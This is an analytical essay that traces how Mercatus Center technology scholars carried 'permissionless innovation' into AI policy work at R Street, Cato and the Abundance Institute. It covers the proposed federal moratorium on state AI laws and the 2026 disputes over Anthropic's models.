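# Mercatus Center alumni in AI policy: where they went and what they carried with them

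## Permissionless innovation and the Mercatus technology programme

The Mercatus Center, which dates from 1980, is a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. It supports graduate students in the university's economics department and publishes research for policymakers. Its technology scholars became known for defending "permissionless innovation", the view that the law should allow new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear. Several of them have since taken their work on artificial intelligence to other think tanks, and one went to the White House and later to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Judging how much of the Mercatus view they kept requires a fairly exact account of it, including the exceptions its main author allowed and the parts he took from elsewhere.

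### How the programme worked

The Mercatus Center's *History and Timeline* places its research in the tradition of F. A. Hayek, James Buchanan and Elinor Ostrom, Nobel laureates whose work casts doubt on central planning in different ways. Charity Navigator's *Mercatus Center* profile names Capitol Hill Campus as the Center's main outreach programme, which brings academic research to policy makers.

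Adam Thierer joined the technology policy programme in 2010. Eggerton's *Thierer Joins George Mason Mercatus Center* reported that he would write about media, free speech and the internet, with a focus on advertising rules, privacy and e-commerce. His range grew over the next twelve years. The Mercatus Center's *Adam Thierer* page lists work on drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing, virtual reality and drug regulation. It also lists a research paper and comments to the federal government on AI, which was on the programme's agenda well before ChatGPT.

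Work of this kind reaches policymakers through ordinary channels. A paper gives legislative staff an argument with sources, and a short version, such as Mercatus's ten-point checklist on permissionless innovation, serves those who won't read the full paper. An agency proposing a rule must normally take public comments and respond to the significant ones, so filing a comment can make officials address an argument they may dislike. Congressional committees also invite outside witnesses to submit written statements and answer questions.

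Thierer's (2024) statement to a House oversight subcommittee shows how his publications build on one another. By then he had moved to the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank. He attached ten principles for AI policy to the four-page statement, which he had published a month earlier for a new House task force, and recommended longer R Street studies below them as further reading. This is good evidence that an argument reached the committee, but no evidence that it changed the mind of anyone on it.

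Among other things, he asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject through an express clause in a statute, or by regulating a field so fully that courts find no room left for the states.

### The default and its exceptions

Thierer set out the idea in full in a book that Mercatus published in 2014 and reissued two years later. He did not coin the term, as the Institute for Policy Innovation's *permissionless innovation vs the precautionary principle* notes, but he did a great deal to popularise it. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), Thierer asks whether inventors must get approval from public officials before they build and sell, which he calls the permission question. He answers that as a rule they need not. He argues that the law should start from "innovation allowed", that officials can deal with problems later if any develop,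 and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance should bear the burden of proof.

The opposing view is the precautionary principle, which would restrict a technology until its developers show that it is safe enough. Thierer describes a severe form, in which developers must prove that an invention will cause no harm to people, laws or cultural norms, a test few inventions could pass. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* introduces a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who describe a milder form in which policymakers weigh possible future harm and act before they are fully certain. They complain that some policymakers treat any precaution as Luddism. The complaint has some merit, because a duty to test a product and report the results is precautionary in their sense but falls well short of requiring proof of harmlessness. Thierer does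 grant that the two principles are ends of a range with many hybrids between them. In his draft *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he treats the choice as whether the law should start closer to restriction or to permission.

Much of the case for the green light rests on losses that nobody sees. When a dangerous product is banned, the people who benefit are visible, but those who would have gained from a product that never appeared do not know what they missed. Thierer illustrates this with Free World Dialup, an early internet calling service that asked the Federal Communications Commission for clearance on the advice of its American lawyers. The commission took 18 months to decide that the telephone rules did not apply. Meanwhile, Skype's foreign founders launched without asking, gained a two-year head start and won the market. The story comes from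 the start-up's own former lawyer, and Skype may have had other advantages, but the example shows how even a favourable ruling can arrive too late to help.

Thierer wants officials to look first to existing law that operates after the fact. Product liability law lets a firm sell without permission but makes it pay for the damage if a court finds its product defective or its warnings inadequate, which gives it a reason to make the next version safer. Contract law holds companies to their promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices and unfair ones, which it defines as those causing substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits do not outweigh. If new rules still seem necessary, Thierer prefers disclosure requirements to bans, wants strict cost-benefit analysis, and would have every new technology rule expire within two years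 unless lawmakers renew it.

The book relies on lawsuits rather than permits to deal with harm, yet it also praises Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Thierer answers that the law should pursue the wrongdoer directly and leave the middleman alone. That works when the wrongdoer is someone other than the company. But if the harmful words come from a company's own AI model, immunity for the company would prevent the lawsuits that justified doing without permits.

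Thierer also says that his principle is "not an absolutist position". He writes that the case for precaution is strongest when harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and weakest when it is unlikely, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. His examples of justified restriction are uranium and bazookas. He adds that prudence is easier to defend for human cloning and genetic experimentation, which could alter what it means to be human. For the extreme cases, he suggests "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle, limited to preventing catastrophe.

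### Roots in the 1990s

Thierer presents this approach as a generalisation of what the United States had already tried with computing. Broadcasters and telephone companies had long worked under licences, price controls and restrictions on entry, but computing escaped most of these. Thierer (2023) describes it in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* as largely "born free". Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no operating licence to sell a computer or a program, and general consumer law covered what they sold.

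The federal government turned that accident into policy during the Clinton administration. It opened the internet to commerce, Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, and in July 1997 the White House issued its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The first of the framework's five principles is "The private sector should lead," and the second is that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. The other three are simple and predictable law where law is necessary, respect for the internet's unusual decentralised character, and consistent rules across borders. President Clinton also issued a directive, printed in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), instructing the heads of departments and agencies to follow these principles in any future action on electronic commerce.

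The framework's claims were less sweeping than those of some later admirers. It dealt with commerce, and it called for government to prevent fraud and protect privacy and intellectual property. The White House also conceded that markets and self-regulation alone might not be enough for electronic payments in the longer term. It is harder to establish that the framework caused the American lead in digital technology than Thierer suggested to Congress when he pointed out that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American. That figure is consistent with his account, but it could equally reflect a huge home market, plentiful venture capital and the federal money that, as the framework acknowledges, helped to finance the early internet.

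The framework came out 17 years before the book, under a Democratic president. So an official who now invokes the light-touch regulation of the 1990s may have picked up the idea from Mercatus, from the Clinton documents, or from living through the period.

### An AI medical adviser under each principle

Suppose a company builds an AI system that recommends treatment based on a patient's symptoms and test results, and wants to sell it directly to the public.

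Under the precautionary principle, the company would have to satisfy a regulator, perhaps with clinical trials, that the advice is safe enough for different kinds of patients. Nobody could buy it until the regulator agreed. Permission would stay conditional after release. The company would have to report errors, and a large update to the model might require another review. Much of the harm from the delay would fall on people who have no doctor to ask.

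Under permissionless innovation, the company would decide when the adviser was ready. It might voluntarily test the system thoroughly and follow a professional code. After release, an injured patient could sue over a defective design or a missing warning, and the Federal Trade Commission could pursue the company for advertising with accuracy claims it could not support. The adviser would reach patients sooner and would probably improve faster. However, a dangerous fault might go unnoticed until it injured a patient, and to win a lawsuit that patient would have to realise that the advice was bad and prove that it caused the injury.

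"Existing law" is ambiguous here because American medical law already contains permission requirements. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test, and Thierer counts that order among his examples of precaution holding back a useful product. He mostly means the law of courts and consumer protection. Yet when Jared Meyer interviewed him about the book, Thierer gave a new drug as an example of an invention that might do serious harm. A medical adviser falls somewhere between a gene test and a drug. A wrong dose can kill a patient, which is physical and irreversible harm, but the company can correct the fault and society survives it. Thierer's criteria would most likely allow the adviser to be sold, with the company liable for any harm it caused.

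### When nobody can learn from the mistake

That reasoning depends on someone surviving to make the correction. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to bring existential risk (a threat to the survival of humanity) into academic debate, wrote in 2002 that our approach to such risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". The objection also applies to disasters far smaller than extinction. A court cannot compensate the dead, and no company can pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a developer least when the potential damage is greatest. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that institutions able to govern a transformative technology take years to build, so a government that waits until the capabilities exist has waited too long. Their argument applies only if transformative AI is possible, which they do not try to prove.

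Thierer took up this challenge in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Writing on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, he and two co-authors replied that civil rights law, consumer protection and product recalls already govern AI systems, and that officials should design new tools for "actual, rather than anticipated, problems". On its own, this reply restates the default without answering Bostrom's argument.

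Thierer's fuller reply, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), came in June. It quotes Bostrom's sentence and argues that even if trial and error fails for some risks, precaution does not automatically become the right default. Thierer argues that rival governments are spending heavily on computing power and will not agree to stop. Some would cheat if they did agree, he says, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 convention on biological weapons and then built a vast secret programme. He also argues that policing AI research everywhere would require surveillance on a scale that itself threatens humanity, and would discourage work that might reduce other dangers. In September he restated the worry about surveillance more sharply on the Technology Liberation Front (2023), writing that authoritarian control over computation and science is a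 real existential risk, and that policymakers were preparing to accept it to avoid a hypothetical one. Instead of bans, he recommends constant communication between governments, professional standards, and agreements among small groups of countries.

This argument is strong against a world regulator with access to every laboratory, but weaker against more modest measures. A national law requiring a handful of companies to test their largest models before release needs no global treaty or surveillance of ordinary researchers. Thierer's point that AI research can run on consumer hardware also fits poorly with his description of the "enormous computing capabilities" behind the most powerful systems. The point is stronger once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can then recall every copy.

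He does accept in the same study that lethal autonomous weapons, and certain uses such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, may require some precautionary regulation. He treats general-purpose AI differently, partly because code, unlike a drone, is not a physical object that inspectors can track.

His exception might nonetheless cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the scenarios that worry his critics, the harm would plainly be catastrophic, irreversible and physical. The contrast between drones and code doesn't matter here, because the test in the book concerns the harm, not its cause. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the pathogen would kill people even though the model's code is intangible.

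The dispute is over the other two criteria, probability and immediacy, and over whether a risk has to meet all five. Thierer's 2016 text lists the adjectives as if they all had to apply, while the summary of the 2023 study joins a very similar list with "or". If every criterion must hold, frontier models fall outside the exception for as long as catastrophe looks speculative, which is how Thierer saw it in 2023. But his own examples fail that test. Governments restrict uranium even though any given buyer is unlikely to build a bomb, because a bomb would be so destructive. The benefit-cost analysis he insists on also supports a looser test, since a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large and certain gain.

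So the exception can extend to frontier models, but only to a limited degree. It could support mandatory testing for specific dangerous abilities, which is roughly what a "light version" of precaution suggests, but it gives little support to a general halt on training. Because the probability and immediacy of harm are questions of evidence, the rules it supports can change as the models do, even if the principle stays the same. A scholar could therefore leave Mercatus, keep the whole doctrine and still come to favour some rules for frontier developers that Thierer opposes.

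### Who counts as an alumnus

From here on, "Mercatus alumni" means people who held a research or programme post at the centre and then left it. This excludes co-authors and allies who never worked there. Four alumni matter most for AI policy. Thierer moved to the R Street Institute in 2022, where he later proposed a "learning period" moratorium, a time-limited halt to certain new AI regulations. Jennifer Huddleston went to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Eli Dourado to the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies. Dean Ball went to the White House and then OpenAI.

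## Cato, the Abundance Institute and the scholars who joined them

Jennifer Huddleston is a lawyer whose main subject is who should make the rules for new technology. As a research fellow at Mercatus, she worked on data privacy, driverless cars and the liability of internet platforms. She was there from about 2018 to 2020, judging by the Mercatus Center's *Jennifer Huddleston* page, which lists a podcast on the technology news of 2018 and a commentary on the lawsuit Uber and Postmates filed at the end of 2019 over California's gig-work law.

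She then directed technology and innovation policy at the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, and later became policy counsel at NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. Silicon Flatirons' *Jennifer Huddleston* profile lists both posts. By 2023 she was writing about AI for Cato, and in March 2024 she testified to a House subcommittee as a Cato research fellow (*White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). She is now a senior fellow, according to the Cato Institute's *Jennifer Huddleston* page.

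### Huddleston on who should regulate AI

Huddleston set out four principles for AI policy in 2023 and repeated them in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (2026). Under these principles, lawmakers should check whether existing rules already cover a concern, prevent what critics call a patchwork of differing state AI laws, improve public understanding of AI, and put safeguards on the government's own use of data and AI. The first principle repeats Thierer's advice almost word for word, while the last comes more from Cato.

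She made the case against the patchwork at length in September 2025, when the Justice Department and the National Economic Council asked for examples of state laws that harm the national economy. In *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* (2025), she argues that a company must follow the law of every state where it has enough customers, wherever its office is. A large firm can absorb the cost, but a small one may give up on the product. She cites a projection that state privacy laws will cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032, and California's own estimate that initial compliance with its privacy law could cost $55 billion.

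Both figures concern privacy, so her case on AI rests largely on analogy. The analogy works well for laws about how developers build a model, because few companies would train a separate model for Colorado. It is weaker for laws about how employers use AI in hiring, because an employer can follow one state's law without changing how it hires in other states. The number of state laws is also a poor measure of the burden, since the Cato Institute's late 2025 count of more than 160 included laws that only set up studies.

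Huddleston supported the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, but she does not want a federal AI agency to take the states' place. She wants Congress to give agencies narrow powers over uses they already understand. Under her approach, the Department of Transportation could regulate driverless cars but would not gain authority over chatbots just because some give traffic advice. States would still control their own purchasing and how their police use AI.

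She also wants Congress to do this work itself. In 2026, she welcomed a 300-page draft AI bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as a sign that Congress was taking up its constitutional role, but she left the details for later analysis. Cato's late-2025 post had already warned that a president can quickly revoke a predecessor's executive order. It also objected to a draft order directing the Federal Trade Commission to judge how state laws affect the truthfulness of AI, because a federal ruling on truth would also threaten speech.

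### When the government is the customer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not allow customers to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it drop those limits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ended its contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Cato Institute says this label forbids federal contractors from working with Anthropic in any capacity. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Cato joined civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in a brief supporting the company.

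Huddleston objected that the government had gone far beyond declining to buy a product. In the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert Warns of First Amendment Stakes in Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), she said that even a real security concern would not justify such broad measures, and urged courts to examine national security claims closely. Before the lawsuit, she had warned in a post that Cato quoted that foreign governments might copy the tactic and threaten American companies with blacklisting.

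A California federal court held in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

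In *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (2026), Huddleston wants Congress to limit what agencies may do with the data they hold, and to stop them from buying data in bulk from brokers when they would otherwise need a warrant to get it. She would also reform Section 702, the surveillance power that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, and require warrants or subpoenas for some police uses of AI. She says an accountable human should be involved in any decision to kill, but she opposes a broad ban on military AI.

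Limits on the state are one of Huddleston's four basic principles. Under her framework, private developers may act without permission, but government agencies often need it. Thierer's book is mainly about the freedom of private developers, and the few limits he has since accepted on weapons and policing are exceptions to a theory about inventors.

She brought some of this with her from Mercatus, where she testified to a state legislature about warrants for electronic information and wrote about adapting the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, to connected devices. At Cato she could pursue that interest further, alongside constitutional lawyers who file briefs and Patrick Eddington, who specialises in surveillance law.

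Her approach leaves a gap in privacy protection. Closing the data-broker loophole would stop agencies from buying the data, but the brokers would still have it. She opposes the state laws that might reduce how much they hold, and prefers a federal privacy law that would bar states from setting stricter rules. Congress has not passed one, so for now protection from private collection depends mostly on the general consumer law that Thierer also relies on.

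### Dourado and the limits to growth

AI is a small part of Eli Dourado's work. He has a doctorate in economics from George Mason and directed the Mercatus technology policy programme, where, according to Cato Unbound, he published on aviation, cryptocurrency, internet governance and intellectual property. He left to become the first policy employee at Boom Supersonic, a start-up developing a faster-than-sound airliner. He returned to research at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University and then became chief economist of the Abundance Institute, according to the center's *Eli Dourado* page. He is now head of strategic investments at Astera, a non-profit that funds science and technology, according to its *Eli Dourado* page.

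His view of AI follows from his view of growth. He told City Journal in 2024 that he judges an economy by total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. By his figures, that productivity grew about 2% a year from around 1920 to 1973 and from 1995 to 2005, but only a little over 0.5% a year under President Biden.

Dourado blames obstacles the country has imposed on itself. He says builders already know how to put up more and cheaper housing, but policy stops them. He contrasts SpaceX, which flew a crude prototype in the desert and learned from it, with a nuclear start-up, which would need a full licence before it could test a cheap, rough reactor.

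If that is right, AI will raise growth little for as long as housing, energy, health care and transport stay constrained. AI can supply better designs, but existing designs already go unused in these sectors. Productivity growth in the whole economy is roughly the average across its sectors, weighted by size. If the constrained sectors make up half the economy and do not improve, and AI lifts productivity growth in the other half to 4% a year, the total is only 2%, the rate Dourado gives for the decades before 1973. AI's effect on growth may also shrink over time, because goods that become cheap tend to take a smaller share of spending, leaving a larger share for the constrained sectors.

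Dourado's own figures fit poorly with the strongest version of this argument. They show productivity growth returning to 2% between 1995 and 2005, as the internet spread, although nobody had loosened the rules on housing or nuclear power. A digital technology can apparently raise growth a lot without those reforms, at least for a while. AI might also weaken some of the constraints, for example by reducing the work of a licence application or by picking drugs that are more likely to pass their trials, though regulators could still refuse approval. His figures end in 2024, so they do not cover the effects of the much stronger models released since.

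Dourado's views on aircraft show the Mercatus approach most clearly. At the time of the interview, American rules banned supersonic flight over land, however quiet the plane. He wanted a noise limit instead, which would address the harm and let engineers decide how to comply. He is less doctrinaire about public money, calling himself "generally libertarian" but accepting government research funding if the results reach the market.

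Most of the interview is about supersonic jets, geothermal drilling, cargo airships and the habits of research agencies, and very little of it is about AI policy. He told his interviewer that he has invested in some of the companies he promotes, including an airship start-up and the drilling company Quaise. His argument is still useful to people who work on AI, because it gives them a reason to care about building permits.

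### From Utah State to the Abundance Institute

Christopher Koopman also directed the Mercatus technology programme before going to Utah, where he helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity in 2018 and became its executive director. He then founded the Abundance Institute, which was active by March 2024, and runs it as chief executive. Dourado and Neil Chilson, who leads the institute's AI work, both moved there from the Center for Growth and Opportunity. Koopman gave up his post at Mercatus, but the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman* page lists him as a senior affiliated scholar there.

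Koopman wanted to do more than research. In the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, he recalls asking himself whether to keep observing problems or to fix them. The article describes a team of 12 who write, make videos, hold events and talk to officials, including at state capitols. Koopman says they speak for "businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". This work applies Thierer's argument about unseen losses, since companies that never form cannot lobby for themselves.

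The institute chose AI and energy as its first subjects for the partnership. Koopman says a new power plant takes 5 to 15 years to get its permits, which is too slow for the growth of AI. He wants energy reform so that AI has enough power to grow. Dourado also supports reform, but because he doubts that AI will do much for the economy unless sectors like energy can grow too.

### Chilson in Congress

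Chilson is a colleague of the Mercatus alumni but not one himself. His International Center for Law & Economics profile, *Neil Chilson*, lists posts at the Federal Trade Commission, where he was acting chief technologist, and later at the Charles Koch Institute, Stand Together and the Utah centre, but none at Mercatus. He works closely with Thierer, and the two reacted together to the most forceful federal action yet against an AI model.

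On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could see no way to comply without shutting them off for everyone. Two days later Chilson and Thierer condemned the order in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, a post on the newsletter *Out of Control*. The title refers to a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, that AI models should need approval, as drugs do. Chilson and Thierer oppose that too, but they thought the order was worse because officials had acted without explanation or published standards. They defended Anthropic's right to sell its models but accused the company of stirring up the panic.

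They also asked Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards and civilian control. This is a real change of emphasis for Thierer, who in 2023 wanted officials to wait for actual problems. But much of the proposed law's purpose is to restrain officials, and the post does not say what developers would have to do. A law that required them to publish their safety tests would fit the description, and one that let the government block a release under published criteria might too.

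Cato reached a similar position a month later. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Juan Londoño (2026) calls drug-style approval "deeply flawed" but says it would at least require officials to give reasons and allow appeals. He wants a statute limited to significant risks. His title closely resembles Chilson and Thierer's, though both were responding to a phrase already in circulation.

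Chilson testified on the subject before a House subcommittee on 30 June, at a hearing on ten bills about American competitiveness. The other witnesses came from Boston Dynamics, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Federation of American Scientists (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"*, 2026). Chilson's (2026) written testimony covers AI, robotics, quantum computing, chip equipment and biotechnology, and cites the post he wrote with Thierer.

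Representative Gabe Evans asked Chilson how China had got ahead in open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. Chilson replied that Chinese companies had little choice, because they "cannot keep up with the frontier models" that American companies build and keep closed. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* (2026) records the exchange. The American lead looks less secure in light of Chilson's own endnotes, which cite a *New York Times* article from five days earlier with a headline about Chinese models closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI.

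Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, one of the bills at the hearing, passed the subcommittee on 1 September. It would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). Chilson does not deserve credit for that vote, because Evans sponsored the bill and needed no persuading. The bill also goes beyond permissionless innovation, which does not require the government to promote anything.

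### The January 2026 letter

The clearest evidence of organised cooperation is a letter to Congress dated 28 January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Its 43 signatories asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws while it writes a national framework. They stressed that existing laws would continue to apply in the meantime, and argued that differing state rules raise prices and burden start-ups most. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, organised the effort, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*.

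Thierer signed for R Street and Chilson for the Abundance Institute. NetChoice, Huddleston's former employer, also signed, as did other trade associations, taxpayer groups and eleven state think tanks. Neither Cato nor Mercatus signed, and Thierer was the only one of the four main alumni who did. Huddleston's absence doesn't indicate dissent, because she had backed much the same policy in her comments four months earlier. Three of the 20 endnotes in those comments cite work that Thierer wrote with others, including a piece with Chilson. These citations are better evidence of a shared argument than a signature would be.

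Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. NetChoice's *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation* calls for a policy grounded in "permissionless innovation", but Huddleston had already left, and a trade association has its own reasons to use the phrase.

### Who pays

Critics see a network that donors built. The journalist Jane Mayer makes the best-known case for this view in her 2016 book *Dark Money*. She argues that the industrialists Charles and David Koch and their allies spent decades financing academic centres, think tanks and campaign groups to advance both their views and their business interests.

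Several of these organisations and scholars do have links to Charles Koch. He helped found Cato in the 1970s, and his foundation has given money to Mercatus and to the Utah centre. The Koch brothers founded Americans for Prosperity. Stand Together, where Chilson worked, is Charles Koch's philanthropic organisation. Huddleston worked for the Charles Koch Foundation before law school and went through the Koch Associate Program, a training scheme. Chilson's past job at Stand Together does not establish who funds the Abundance Institute.

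Huddleston's 2025 comments carry a disclaimer that they do not represent "any particular party or special interest group". Any advocate could write that, so the scholars' actions are better evidence of their independence. Cato's staff publicly resisted the Koch brothers when the brothers sued over control of the institute in 2012. In 2026 Cato went to court against a Republican administration, and Chilson and Thierer defended a company whose lobbying they dislike. These choices are hard to explain as service to a party or to the AI industry as a whole.

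These disputes are weaker evidence about donors, because a libertarian donor would probably have approved of all of them. A better test would be a case in which a scholar's conclusion cost a major funder money, and none of these disputes was such a case. Donors can also shape a field without changing anyone's mind, by paying for jobs that suit people who already agree with them. Huddleston worked for the Koch foundation before law school and Mercatus, so she may well have formed much of her outlook before she joined Mercatus.

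## Adam Thierer at R Street and the moratorium on state AI laws

Adam Thierer moved from Mercatus to the free-market R Street Institute in 2022, according to both organizations' profiles of him. He had worked on technology policy since 1991, with earlier posts at Cato and the Heritage Foundation. He had also already published on federalism, the division of power between the federal government and the states, which became central to his work on AI.

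Thierer's first two long AI studies at R Street came out in the spring of 2023. The March study argued for permissionless innovation as the default for AI. *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2023), published in April, described what could replace regulation. He thought developers should reduce the risks of algorithms but could not realistically eliminate them, and he pointed to organisations that were already developing best-practice frameworks, audits and impact assessments. He objects to AI audits only when a state requires them.

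### From a short paper to a House bill

On 29 May 2024 Thierer published a short paper proposing a "learning period" moratorium. Colorado had just enacted a broad AI law, and California was considering a bill on frontier models. He wanted Congress to block new general-purpose AI regulators, new licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state or local rules that obstruct a national market. He argued that the moratorium would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and give officials time to find out which problems needed new rules.

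Existing law would still apply to AI. Thierer also said that preemption would need exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement, where states have traditionally been in charge. He did not say how long the pause should last.

Six days later he took the proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. His written testimony, Thierer (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, reprints the whole paper. He also asked Congress to require federal agencies to review how they already regulate AI, so that lawmakers could see the gaps.

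In April 2025, Thierer sent his moratorium proposal to a House Energy and Commerce Committee working group on data privacy, which had asked for views on state AI laws. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) said comprehensive preemption would be best, but offered the moratorium as a fallback because he doubted that Congress could agree on a federal framework. He counted more than 900 AI bills introduced in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024, though most bills never become law.

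In May the same committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget bill. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Thierer trace its progress in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), a guide for the public. The committee approved its part on 14 May. Thierer testified for the moratorium before a subcommittee on 21 May, and the House passed the whole bill the next day.

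A budget bill needs only 51 votes in the Senate, but a Senate rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. To get around this rule, Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including some on child safety. Thierer endorsed the compromise, but Blackburn soon abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for removal once the provision was lost, so the margin overstates the opposition.

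### The two precedents

Thierer modelled his proposed moratorium on two federal laws. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from taxing internet access or imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 kept federal regulators from writing most passenger safety rules for private spaceflight while the industry was young.

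Both laws are much narrower than an AI moratorium. A tax ban reduces a state's revenue but does not stop the state from protecting people from injury. The space law still lets regulators protect people on the ground, and it concerns passengers who accept the risks before they board, whereas a job applicant screened out by an AI system has made no such choice.

The precedents also suggest that such a pause can last a long time. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight pause is due to expire in 2028, 24 years after it began. Thierer regards both laws as successes, but a state legislator could fairly ask when the learning period would end.

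### What the House bill would have stopped

The House bill differed from Thierer's plan in scope as well as length. He wanted to pause certain new rules at every level of government. The bill would have restrained only states and their cities and counties, so Congress and federal agencies could still regulate. It would also have barred states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed.

The moratorium covered state laws that singled out AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", meaning software whose scores or recommendations materially influence a human decision. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job.

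California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his April 2025 comments, Thierer said a moratorium should at least block laws of this kind, because they reach far beyond the state that passes them. The House bill would also have blocked SB 1047, because SB 1047's requirements applied only to AI developers.

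Colorado's 2024 law gave developers and business users of "high-risk" AI duties meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Thierer wanted Congress to halt such laws. The exceptions in his 2024 paper might have saved part of Colorado's law, because the law also covers decisions about education and insurance. The House bill had no such exceptions and would have suspended the law's AI-specific duties.

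Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state could instead strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making in lending. That might not have worked, because the bill's definition of an automated decision system included software built on ordinary statistics. A law aimed at automated lending could still have singled out systems the bill protected, and a court would have had to decide whether it did.

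Thierer's 2024 proposal and the House bill differ most on election deepfakes. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, cites laws in New Hampshire and Alabama against AI deepfakes in political campaigns. Thierer's proposal probably would not have affected them, because they create no regulator or licence and hardly obstruct a national market. The House bill would have blocked a civil ban confined to AI fakes. To keep such a ban, a state would have had to broaden it to cover deceptive fakes in general, including those made with ordinary editing software.

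Lichfield, a former editor of *WIRED*, calls the bill much broader than Thierer's original proposal, which he says addresses only rules for developers. He is right about the bill, but the original is a little broader than he says. Thierer opens his paper by criticizing Colorado's law, which also binds businesses that use AI but don't develop it.

### Did the idea come from Thierer?

Thierer said in an interview that he floated the idea of a moratorium in 2024, drawing on the 1998 tax law, and that he wrote none of the language before Congress, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, an excerpt from a news report. Lichfield also names him as the first to propose a learning period, and another report, which R Street excerpts as *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, credits him with proposing a moratorium. These credits come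 from Thierer and journalists, not from the legislators or aides who would know where the text came from.

The committee's bill appeared less than six weeks after Thierer's comments, so the timing supports the idea that he influenced it, but the content does not. The bill had none of the most distinctive parts of his plan, which were the limits on federal regulators and the exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement. Both would have paused state AI laws while keeping existing general law in force, but a drafter could have arrived at that without reading Thierer.

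The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out in July that Republicans in Congress had also spent years trying to preempt state privacy laws. Thierer wrote to a group working on privacy, and in his comments he quoted lawmakers who already shared his view. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had warned against regulating as "Europe or California regulates". Representative Jay Obernolte had called 50 sets of state rules an enormous barrier to innovation.

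These lawmakers had not agreed on a federal standard to replace the state laws, and a moratorium let them act without one. If Thierer influenced the bill, it was most likely by giving them the idea of a moratorium. But they could also have taken that idea from the 1998 tax law, which Republicans who work on internet policy would have known well.

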